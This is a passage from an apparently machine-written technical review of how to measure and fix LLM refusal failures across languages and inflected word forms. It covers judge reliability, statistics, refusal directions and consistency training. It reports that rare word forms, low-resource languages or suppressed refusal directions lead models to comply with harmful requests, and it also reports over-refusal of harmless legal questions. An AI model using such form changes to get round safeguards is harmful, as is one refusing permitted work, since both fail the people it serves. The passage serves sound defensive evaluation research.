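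In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 English answers from two models. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful, so the judges disagreed much more often about harmful answers than about the rest. OpenAI's moderation tool, which was given each answer without the request, wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Success rates also depended on the choice of cutoff. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counted but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

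### When the refusal is inflected

Matching answers against a list of refusal phrases produces errors even in English. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), this method matched the majority label of three annotators on only 80% of 200 answers, and it counted more refusals than the annotators did. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a pattern that failed on several answers because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

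Inflection adds a larger problem, because the words of the refusal change form too. In Turkish, "can't" is part of the verb. A tester might list *yardımcı olamam* ("I can't help"), or shorten it to *yardımcı ol* to catch more forms:

| Answer | Meaning | *yardımcı olamam* | *yardımcı ol* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yardımcı olamam.* | I can't help. | finds it | finds it |
| *Yardımcı olamıyorum.* | I'm not able to help. | misses it | finds it |
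| *Yardımcı olamayız.* | We can't help. | misses it | finds it |
| *Yardım edemem.* | I can't help (another verb). | misses it | misses it |
| *Yardımcı olabilirim.* | I can help. | correctly ignores it | wrongly counts it as a refusal |

The longer pattern misses refusals, and the shorter one also matches an offer of help. Translating an English list of refusal phrases into Turkish would give only one form of each.

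A better list of refusal phrases would be drawn from models' own answers. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), whose own list covers only English, suggests collecting refusals from a small sample of answers, extracting the most common openings, and keeping those that predict refusal. For a test of word forms, the sample should include answers to every form. A Finnish model may repeat the user's wording, as in *En voi neuvoa talon maalaamisessa* ("I can't advise on painting a house"), so a list built only from answers to the base form could miss refusals of other forms and create a false difference in refusal rates between them.

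In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) studied over-refusal of harmless requests about criminal law. They built French and German refusal lists from models' own answers, had native speakers refine them, and added a judge model. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Apertus 8B's refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. The German list could have missed refusals, so the researchers read German answers the program had labelled as non-refusals and confirmed they were real answers.

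Another option is to train a classifier to recognise refusals. Azime and colleagues trained one on African languages that reached an F1 score above 90 (out of 100), compared with less than 70 for an existing multilingual classifier. The training and test refusals came from the same model, though, so their classifier may do worse on refusals in another style.

### Checking a judge with native speakers

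A judge model that works well in one language may work badly in another. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the best judge in one language was not always the best in another, and that knowledge of a language didn't predict judging ability. Tiny Aya, for example, scored highest on a Korean knowledge test but lowest as a judge of safety in Korean. Yet a survey of 33 studies, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found that most relied on a single judge model.

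To check a judge, native speakers label a sample of answers with the same four labels the judge uses. They shouldn't see which labels the judge assigned or know which word form is the base. The sample needs enough answers of every kind from every word form, including answers the judge declines to label. Dahir's judge, a Claude model, refused to label 34 of 800 answers, and 17 of these were unclear answers in Somali. Dropping the answers it refused to label would have left out many of the difficult cases.

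Agreement can look better than it is. Suppose the judge and the speakers each label 95% of answers as refusals. They would agree on 90.5% of answers by chance alone ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). If they actually agree on 93%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only

$$\kappa = \frac{0.93 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.26$$

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns about this problem, although it found refusal to be one of the more consistent labels across languages. Even a perfect kappa can mean little. Dahir, a native speaker, agreed with the judge on all 74 sampled answers, but acknowledges that most were stock refusals or obvious nonsense. Only six were compliant, and Dahir could see the judge's label for every answer.

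Once the speakers have labelled enough answers, the tester can correct the refusal rate with a formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that the judge labels as refusals, $q_1$ is the share of real refusals it labels correctly, and $q_0$ is the share of non-refusals it labels correctly.

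Suppose the judge reports refusal rates of 96% for the base form and 91% for a changed form, and in both forms it correctly labels 98% of refusals ($q_1 = 0.98$) and 80% of non-refusals ($q_0 = 0.80$). The corrected rates are 97.4% and 91.0%, so the gap is 6.4 points rather than 5. But if the judge correctly labels only 93% of refusals in the changed form, the corrected rate for that form is 97.3%, and the gap nearly disappears. The speakers therefore have to check the judge separately for each form.

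*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. Estimating $q_0$ is also difficult when nearly every answer is a refusal. A random sample of 100 answers might include only five that aren't, so the tester may need a much larger sample.

### Comparing the same requests in two forms

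Now suppose that speakers have checked all the labels by hand, and the rates really are 96% and 91%. Of 200 requests, the model refused 192 in the base form and 182 in the changed form. Each request appears in both forms, so the tester can also count how the answers pair up. These numbers are invented:

| | Changed form refused | Changed form not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base form refused | 176 | 16 | 192 |
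| Base form not refused | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 requests that got different results. If the form made no difference, these should split about evenly, like 22 coin tosses. They split 16 to 6, and the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(16 - 6)^2}{16 + 6} = \frac{100}{22} \approx 4.55$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 4.55 or more about 3.3% of the time ($p \approx 0.033$), so the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

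But the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the formula is an approximation and only 22 pairs differ. With so few, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as both Dahir and Kucherenko and colleagues did. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 6, in either direction, has a probability of 5.2%, just above the standard 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 0.5 to 9.5 points. The form may well matter, but the effect could be negligible or almost twice as large as measured.

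The same totals can also come from much stronger evidence. If the model had refused 10 requests only in the base form and none only in the changed form, the rates would still be 96% and 91%, but the exact probability would be 0.2%. A published test should therefore report all four counts.

The tester should then run the same comparison on how often the model gives harmful help. If the model answered seven of the 16 requests it no longer refused with nonsense, the changed form is less dangerous than the 5-point gap in refusals implies.

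### Requests that fail in only one form

The average refusal rate across the two forms is 93.5%, but the model refused only 176 of the 200 requests in both, or 88%. This all-forms-refused rate matters because a user needs only one form that works. For $n$ requests, let $r_{if}$ be 1 if the model refuses request $i$ in form $f$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{f} r_{if}$$

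The product is 1 only when the model refuses every form of the request. With more forms, the average can hide much more. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests in each of six forms:

| Which requests fail | Average refusal rate | All six forms refused |
|---|---|---|
| The same 5% of requests in every form | 95% | 95% |
| Requests fail independently in each form | 95% | 74% |
| Different requests in each form, with no overlap | 95% | 70% |

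Requests that fail in every form are probably hard for the model to refuse regardless of word form. The average can also hide a single weak form, since five forms at 97% and one at 85% have the same average as six forms at 95%. So the tester needs the rate for each form as well as the all-forms rate.

The all-forms rate can fall but never rise as the tester adds forms, so it can be compared between models only when they are tested on the same forms. It also falls by chance, because each extra attempt gives the model another opportunity to fail, even if the wording is identical. With six forms, a fair comparison would therefore send the base form six times and calculate the share of requests that the model refuses every time. Only the difference between this share and the all-forms rate is evidence that changing the form matters.

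### Repeated answers and many comparisons

Models often answer identical requests differently, because they usually choose each token partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls the randomness). A judge labelled the answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

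Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the computation and to an inconsistent judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends sampling one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

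In the invented example, two runs of the same form might also give different results on 22 requests, so the evidence for an effect of word form is the uneven split among those requests rather than their number. A tester can check this by running the base form twice and counting how many labels change.

When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times, the Qwen3 judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. Testers should therefore try every word form the same number of times and compare the share of answers that are refusals, rather than whether the model ever failed to refuse.

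If a model answers each of 200 requests ten times in each form, running McNemar's test on all 2,000 pairs would exaggerate the evidence, because the test assumes the pairs are independent and there are still only 200 requests. One solution is to calculate each request's refusal rate in both forms and then use a paired bootstrap, as Dahir did with single answers. A program draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping both forms of each request together, and recalculates the gap in refusal rates between the forms. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the gaps forms the confidence interval. If several requests share a template, the program should draw whole templates instead of individual requests.

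Testing many forms also makes false alarms more likely. With 15 Finnish cases and a 5% standard for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54% ($1 - 0.95^{15}$) if the tests are independent. Kucherenko and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which they applied to one set of 20 comparisons and another of 12. The method sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest. For 15 tests, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/15, or 0.0033, the next no more than 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The invented result ($p \approx 0.033$) would pass if the tester had planned only that comparison, but not if it were the smallest of 15 $p$-values.

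### Separating the model, the request and the language

With many models, requests and forms, a tester may want to know which of them is responsible for a failure. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, address this question for languages with item response theory, which test designers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the models are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

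$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | how safe the model is in general |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
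| $\beta_i$ | how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | how much harder the language makes all prompts |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
| $\alpha_i$ | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. In an invented example for another language, a model has $\theta = 2$ and $\delta = -0.3$, and a prompt has $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. The bracket is $1.7 - 0.7 = 1$, so the probability of a safe answer is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. If the translation of this one prompt raises $\tau$ to 1, the bracket becomes 0 and the probability falls to 50%.

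The data alone can't fully determine these terms, because raising every $\tau$ for a language has the same effect as raising $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language and held their $\tau$ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other $\tau$ values towards zero unless the data provide strong evidence against this.

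The researchers used MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages, including Korean, Bengali and Swahili. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models, mostly smaller ones, and collected ten answers per prompt, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 (fully harmful) to 5 (a safe refusal), or 0 if it was invalid. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. Two of the researchers and three native speakers checked 300 answers and mostly agreed with its scores, but the native speakers covered only Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The checkers used Google Translate for the other languages.

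Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of the 61 configurations (each one model at one randomness setting) were weaker in English than in the low-resource languages. Across the Grok models, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this difference, because another model found it in only 2.2% of the Grok answers it checked, and removing those answers changed each rate by less than a percentage point. The count of 22 exaggerates how common the pattern is because it can include the same model at several settings. Sixteen of the 22 were Grok configurations, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude. With one setting per model, 6 of 16 models were weakest in English.

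The $\tau$ values helped find faulty prompts. The largest were for a request about hot-wiring a car, which the Bengali version had turned into a question about warming one up. Across all prompts, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

To adapt the model to word forms, a tester could replace the language $L$ with a form $f$ and use the base form instead of English as the reference:

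$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jf}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_f + \tau_{if})\big]\Big)$$

A high $\gamma_f$ for the Finnish illative (*taloon*) would mean that models in general find requests in this form harder to refuse. A strongly negative $\delta_{jf}$ would suggest that one model is weak on this form. A high $\tau_{if}$ would flag one request in one form, perhaps because the ending is wrong or changes the meaning, so a native speaker should check it first. Testers would still need paraphrases that keep the base noun form to separate the effect of the ending from that of the new sentence.

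Some of the assumptions fit word forms less well. Zhang and colleagues treated invalid answers as missing at random, which did little harm when these were only 0.7% of the data. In a test of rare endings, the model would fail to understand the hardest forms most often, so the tester should analyse these failures separately. Choosing anchors is also risky. In a simulation where half of the prompts had become harder, all by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, compared with 50% for a random choice. A rare ending that weakens refusal for many requests could cause the same problem.

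The method also needs many models. With only one, $\gamma_f$ and $\delta_{jf}$ always appear together, so collecting more data from that model cannot separate them. A tester with two or three models would learn more from the paired counts.

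## Finding where in the model a refusal fails

Suppose a model refuses a request containing *talo* but answers the same request containing *taloon*, and native speakers have confirmed both the sentences and the labels. The model may have misunderstood the changed form, missed the harm in it, or detected the harm and answered anyway. A tester can narrow down the cause by checking that the model understands the changed request, then looking for a signal of harm in its internal activations, and then testing whether that signal leads to a refusal. The comprehension check has to come first because a model that misreads the sentence may show no harm signal even if it recognises harm well.

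Comprehension questions work with any model, but reading activations requires an open one. With a closed model, the nearest substitute is to ask in a separate conversation whether the request is harmful. This is weaker evidence, because asking directly may prompt a judgement that the model doesn't use when it answers the request.

### How a model reassembles a split word

A model can fail to understand a word very early, while it is still putting the word together. A language model processes text in layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. If the tokenizer splits *talossa* ("in the house") into *talo* and *ssa*, neither token alone has the full meaning, so the layers have to combine them, a process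 researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early example, in which neurons responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into *Libert* and *arian*.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word. Busigin and Pinter took English words that the tokenizer keeps whole, fed the model each word in two pieces, and compared the activations near the end of the network with those for the whole word. Most of the combining happened in the second of the 32 layers. Attention passed information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combined the two. Words in six pieces needed only a few more layers. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they examined.

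However, reassembly often fails. The split *fo · lder* gave activations very similar to those for "folder" (0.94, where 1 means the same direction), but the similarity between *fo · od* and "food" was only 0.51. The model handled *ad · vanced* well, but after *advance · d* it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if *d* had started a new word. So reassembly can fail even when the cut falls between a word and its ending, at least when the model has rarely seen the word cut that way.

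Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, also studied words that the tokenizer normally splits. They took the activations at a word's last token and inserted them into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. Llama 2 7B reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. It may still have encoded the meaning of many of the other 22.6%, since that meaning could be spread over several tokens.

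These results can be used to argue that a model handles inflected words well or badly. The Finnish ending *ssa* follows thousands of nouns, so a model has many examples of how it combines with a stem and may handle a regular form easily even if the word is rare. A form like *talona*, which the toy tokenizer cut as *talon · a*, may be harder because its first piece is misleading and the model has fewer examples to learn from. Both studies used English, and Busigin and Pinter could not test the words that matter most here, those that are always split, because such words have no whole version for comparison.

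They did find that a simple classifier applied to an early layer of Llama 2 could distinguish successful reassemblies from failed ones, with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier only had to separate the best fifth of the splits from the worst fifth, which is easier than judging every word. For Finnish, a tester would first need another way to establish which forms the model understands, and comprehension questions are still the obvious choice.

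### Probes and refusal directions

If the model understands the changed request, the tester can look for a signal of harm. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The tester collects the activations $h$ from one layer, usually at the end of the prompt, for many harmful and harmless requests. A program then fits weights $w$ and an offset $c$ so that

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

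is high for the harmful requests and low for the others. Here $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability.

A simpler method takes the difference between average activations. If $\mu_H$ is the average for harmful requests and $\mu_N$ the average for harmless ones, the direction $v$ and the score $s$ of a request $x$ are

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

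Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the harmful average be (4, 3) and the harmless average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless one −0.2, with a midpoint of 2.3. A request with activations (3, 1) scores 2.6, just on the harmful side. If changing a word's ending moved the activations to (2, 1), the request would score 2.0 and fall on the harmless side.

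Many papers call this difference a refusal direction. The name is slightly misleading because a model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference reflects the harmfulness of the requests as well as refusal. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful ones that it answered isolates refusal better.

The tester should fit the probe on requests with words in their base forms, then test it on different requests with changed forms. Each harmful request needs a matching harmless one, or the probe may learn to recognise topics. The tester should also try every layer, since the signal may be strongest at different layers for different forms.

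A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the signal and check how the answers change. In Kompella and Mahajan's experiment on Sarvam-30B, strengthening the harm signal restored 65% of the missing refusals, compared with about 13% for a random change of the same size, so most of the effect came from the harm signal and not from disturbing the model. Boosting the signal only once failed because the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output.

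### Similar directions in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared refusal directions between languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* and found them nearly parallel. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, consists of harmful and harmless English prompts with machine translations into 13 languages, including Polish, Russian, German and Korean. When they suppressed the English direction, refusals largely disappeared in the other languages too, and suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had similar effects. Strengthening a direction made models refuse more in nearly every language. The direction therefore at least partly causes refusal, and models don't seem to learn a separate one for each language.

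If Polish and English share a refusal direction, two forms of the same Finnish word, such as *talo* and *taloon*, probably share one too. Any difference in refusal between the forms would then have to come from how strongly each one activates that direction.

Wang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless requests were less well separated outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each request's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

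$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average is near 1 for tight groups that are far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. They conclude that weak separation is a key reason refusal fails in other languages.

Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well, so a silhouette score alone is a poor predictor of refusal. Yoruba's score in Llama was 0.32, better than German's, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that still lies too close to the harmless ones.

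### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very few resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* added three more and tested Qwen2.5 14B:

| Language | Noun cases | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | none except a possessive | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | six | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | none | 61.5% | 0.085 |
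| Bashkir | six | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | none, but an object marker | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Belarusian and Bashkir are both richly inflected, but their compliance rates differ by 63 percentage points. Tajik, a close relative of Persian, has much simpler nouns than either and the highest rate of all, so inflection doesn't determine the order. The model's familiarity with each language is a more likely explanation, since Belarusian has more language resources than the other two and resembles Russian, which has far more text. Agglutination could still contribute, because Bashkir is agglutinative and Belarusian is fusional, but one language of each type is too few to tell.

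Strengthening the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This may be partly because the signal appears in different layers. The study used layer 30 for all the languages, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction in layers 20 to 25. A tester who looked only at the best layer for English could wrongly conclude that a rare form carries no signal.

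The high compliance rates may also overstate the danger, because compliance includes any answer that isn't a refusal. Even in Belarusian, only about 16% of requests got harmful answers. The study didn't separately check comprehension, so some of the Bashkir and Tajik answers may be confused. The translations came from Google, and the check on them relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which made it weakest for Bashkir.

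### Readable harm without refusal

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using an expanded version of PolyRefuse. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Khmer and Swahili.

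A single harm direction, computed from the ten high-resource languages, separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several where the model rarely refused. A complete failure to represent harm therefore can't explain most of the missing refusals. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction on average, so a cutoff that worked in English could miss them even though they still scored above harmless requests in the same language.

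As a test, they trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They strengthened the harm signal when the classifier detected harm and removed it otherwise, to avoid needless refusals. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of the harmful requests that Gemma still failed to refuse. For Qwen, it had detected the harm in 67.8% of such requests, but the stronger signal still produced no refusal.

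Some of this may not be a failure to act, for two reasons. First, the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections and are not matched pairs, so the direction may partly track topic or style. Second, the models may not have understood the prompts. In the four low-resource languages with exam results, the three models answered between 23% and 35% of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Either the exam underestimated the models or they understood very little. One alarming word in an Amharic sentence might be enough to produce a high harm score, even if the model doesn't understand what the user wants.

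In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) dealt with the first problem by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length. They then translated both into 17 other languages. Probes in three models still detected harm with an AUC of at least 0.85 in every language group except the lowest-resource one. Harm remained detectable in Turkish, but in Yoruba and Zulu the probes fell close to chance in the later layers.

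They call the most common pattern subthreshold activation, meaning that a harm signal is present but does not raise the refusal signal enough. By their classification, both signals were usually weak, and they found no case of a strong harm signal with a suppressed refusal. These labels depend on the cutoffs they chose. They also group Turkish with Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, so the results reveal little about the effect of Turkish endings.

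One of their comparisons stays within Korean. Translating requests into Korean, back into English and into Korean again raised the share that Aya Expanse 8B answered from 14% to 51%. So rewording alone can greatly change how often a model answers, although repeated translation may also have changed or blurred what some requests asked for.

### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. A silhouette score uses distances across all the dimensions of the activations, while an AUC uses only the position along one line. Suppose each activation has 100 numbers that vary randomly with standard deviation 1, and harm shifts just one of them by 2. Typical distances are about 14.14 within a group and 14.28 between groups, so the silhouette score is about 0.01, but the AUC for the shifted number alone is 0.92. Harm can therefore be easy to read in a language where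 the silhouette score makes the harmful and harmless groups seem almost completely mixed.

AUC has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't change if every score in a language drops by 3, even though a model with a fixed cutoff may then stop refusing. The weak separation that Wang and colleagues describe is therefore compatible with the shifted scores that Aziz and colleagues found. Both studies also found that the harmful requests a model answered tend to lie near the boundary with harmless ones.

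The findings on the directions themselves are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues found them nearly parallel across languages, while Ifebi and colleagues found that the harm signal in the lowest-resource languages was almost at right angles to the English one. Ifebi and colleagues compared the weights of fitted probes. With thousands of activations and only 770 requests, many different sets of weights can separate the same data, so large angles between probes may exaggerate the difference. But *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* used average activations and also found that the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged from the English one, so the near-parallel pattern probably does not hold in very low-resource languages.

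Scoring adds more uncertainty. Wang et al. and Aziz et al. tested the same models on PolyRefuse's 572 harmful test prompts in each language, but used different judges. The table gives the percentage of prompts the models did not refuse.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, Wang | Llama 3.1 8B, Aziz | Gemma 2 9B, Wang | Gemma 2 9B, Aziz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| German | 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
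| Polish | 9.1 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 49.5 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 79.2 | 56.6 | 33.4 |

Llama is clearly less safe in Polish than in German according to Wang's figures, but practically as safe according to Aziz's. A tester should resolve the disagreement over labels before looking for a cause inside the model, because the apparent gap may be a scoring error.

The main disagreement is about the remedy. If the model barely represents harm in a word form, it needs to learn more, but if the score has only shifted, a few examples may be enough to correct the cutoff. The results of Aziz and colleagues suggest that the right remedy depends on the model, even within one language.

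Some causes of language gaps are unlikely to cause a form gap. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Kompella and Mahajan found that the subnetworks most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. They suggest this may be why refusal fails in one language and not another. Two forms of a Tamil noun would presumably pass through mostly the same subnetworks, so this mechanism should affect both.

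### More than one kind of refusal

A model can decline because a request is dangerous, because it lacks some ability, or because the request makes no sense. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for eleven such categories, including hate speech, unsupported tasks and incomplete requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlap but are far from identical. Suppressing the safety direction left many of the other refusals in place.

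However, strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and often refused almost all of each. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as by warning about harm or saying the request was unclear. Joad and colleagues trace this to a core of internal features that all the categories share, and other features specific to one style or topic.

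A blind refusal of an odd case form, in which the model declines without noticing the hazard, might therefore be the kind of refusal it gives to unclear requests, and could disappear once the user explains the word. Checking the reasons the model gives for refusing can reveal this. The result also suggests that strengthening refusal in general may restore refusals in a rare form only by making the model less useful.

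### Comparing the scores of two forms

For a form gap, the most informative comparison is between the scores of the same requests in both forms. These averages are invented, using the cutoff of 2.3 from the earlier example:

| Case | Harmful, base form | Harmful, changed form | Twin, base form | Twin, changed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm signal lost | 4.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| All scores shifted | 4.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
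| Harm signal intact | 4.8 | 4.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the model answers the changed form in all three cases, the refusal rates are the same even though the causes differ. When the signal is lost, the probe gives the harmful request and its twin nearly the same score. When all the scores have shifted, the 5-point difference between the two remains, and only the cutoff is wrong. When the signal is intact, the failure happens later in the model, and the tester can check whether strengthening the harm signal restores the refusal. Testers should run the same comparison on paraphrases that keep the base noun.

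No one seems to have published such a comparison for inflected forms, so the causes and remedies below are inferences from the studies of languages and of English words.

| Result for the changed form | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails the comprehension questions | The form is rare, or the model reassembles it badly | Confirm the sentence with a native speaker, then train on more ordinary text with such forms |
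| The model understands, but no layer separates harmful requests from their twins | Recognition failure | Add harmful requests and harmless twins in these forms to the safety training |
| Harmful requests and twins both score lower but remain well separated | Shifted scores with an unchanged cutoff | Adjust the cutoff using a few examples of both kinds |
| The harm score is as high as for the base form, but the model answers | Execution failure | Train the model to refuse across varied forms, and measure over-refusal |
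| Paraphrases with the base noun show the same drop | The new sentence, not the ending | Vary sentence types in the safety training |
| The model declines both the harmful request and its twin | Confusion or general caution | Add harmless requests in these forms, with helpful answers |

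## Training refusal to stay the same across forms

Once a tester has found a form gap and narrowed down its cause, a developer has four main ways to close it.

| Option | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Add inflected examples to the safety data | Checked sentences in many forms, each with a refusal or a helpful answer | The model understands the forms but misses the harm in them |
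| Align the language with the model's behaviour in a stronger one | Accurate translations, and reliable refusal in the stronger language | The model refuses too little in the whole language |
| Consistency training | Sentences that make the same request in different forms, and reliable refusal of the base form | The model refuses the base form but not the others |
| Guard classifier | Labelled prompts in many forms and languages | A service can't retrain the model, or wants a second barrier |

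Adding training examples is the simplest option, and it has worked on related problems. The effect of fine-tuning on past-tense requests carried over to new requests, adding Morpheus's randomly inflected copies made question answering more robust, and the MSafeTemp training data lowered unsafe-answer rates even in languages it didn't contain. However, some of the models trained for safety also refused more harmless requests. The evidence for the other options comes from changes of language or tokenization, so we can only infer that it applies to word endings.

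### Penalising different responses

Consistency training uses the model's own response to a base prompt as the target for changed versions of that prompt. Let $x$ be the base prompt and $x'$ a changed one. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, supplies the target, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. A simple version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

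where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term keeps the model's response to the base prompt as it was. The second penalises the model for responding differently to the changed prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose there are two possible responses, refusing and helping, and the frozen copy refuses the base prompt 95% of the time. If the model in training refuses the changed prompt 80% of the time, the divergence is $0.95 \ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.20) \approx 0.09$. The divergence is about 0.70 if the model in training refuses 40% of the time, and zero if it refuses 95% of the time. A real model has too many possible responses to compare them all, so the program samples a response from the frozen copy and compares the two models'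 probabilities for each next token.

Without the frozen copy, a model could become consistent by refusing neither version. But the method also preserves any weakness in the original model. If the frozen copy refuses the base form only 80% of the time, a perfectly trained model will refuse every form 80% of the time.

### The same text, cut differently

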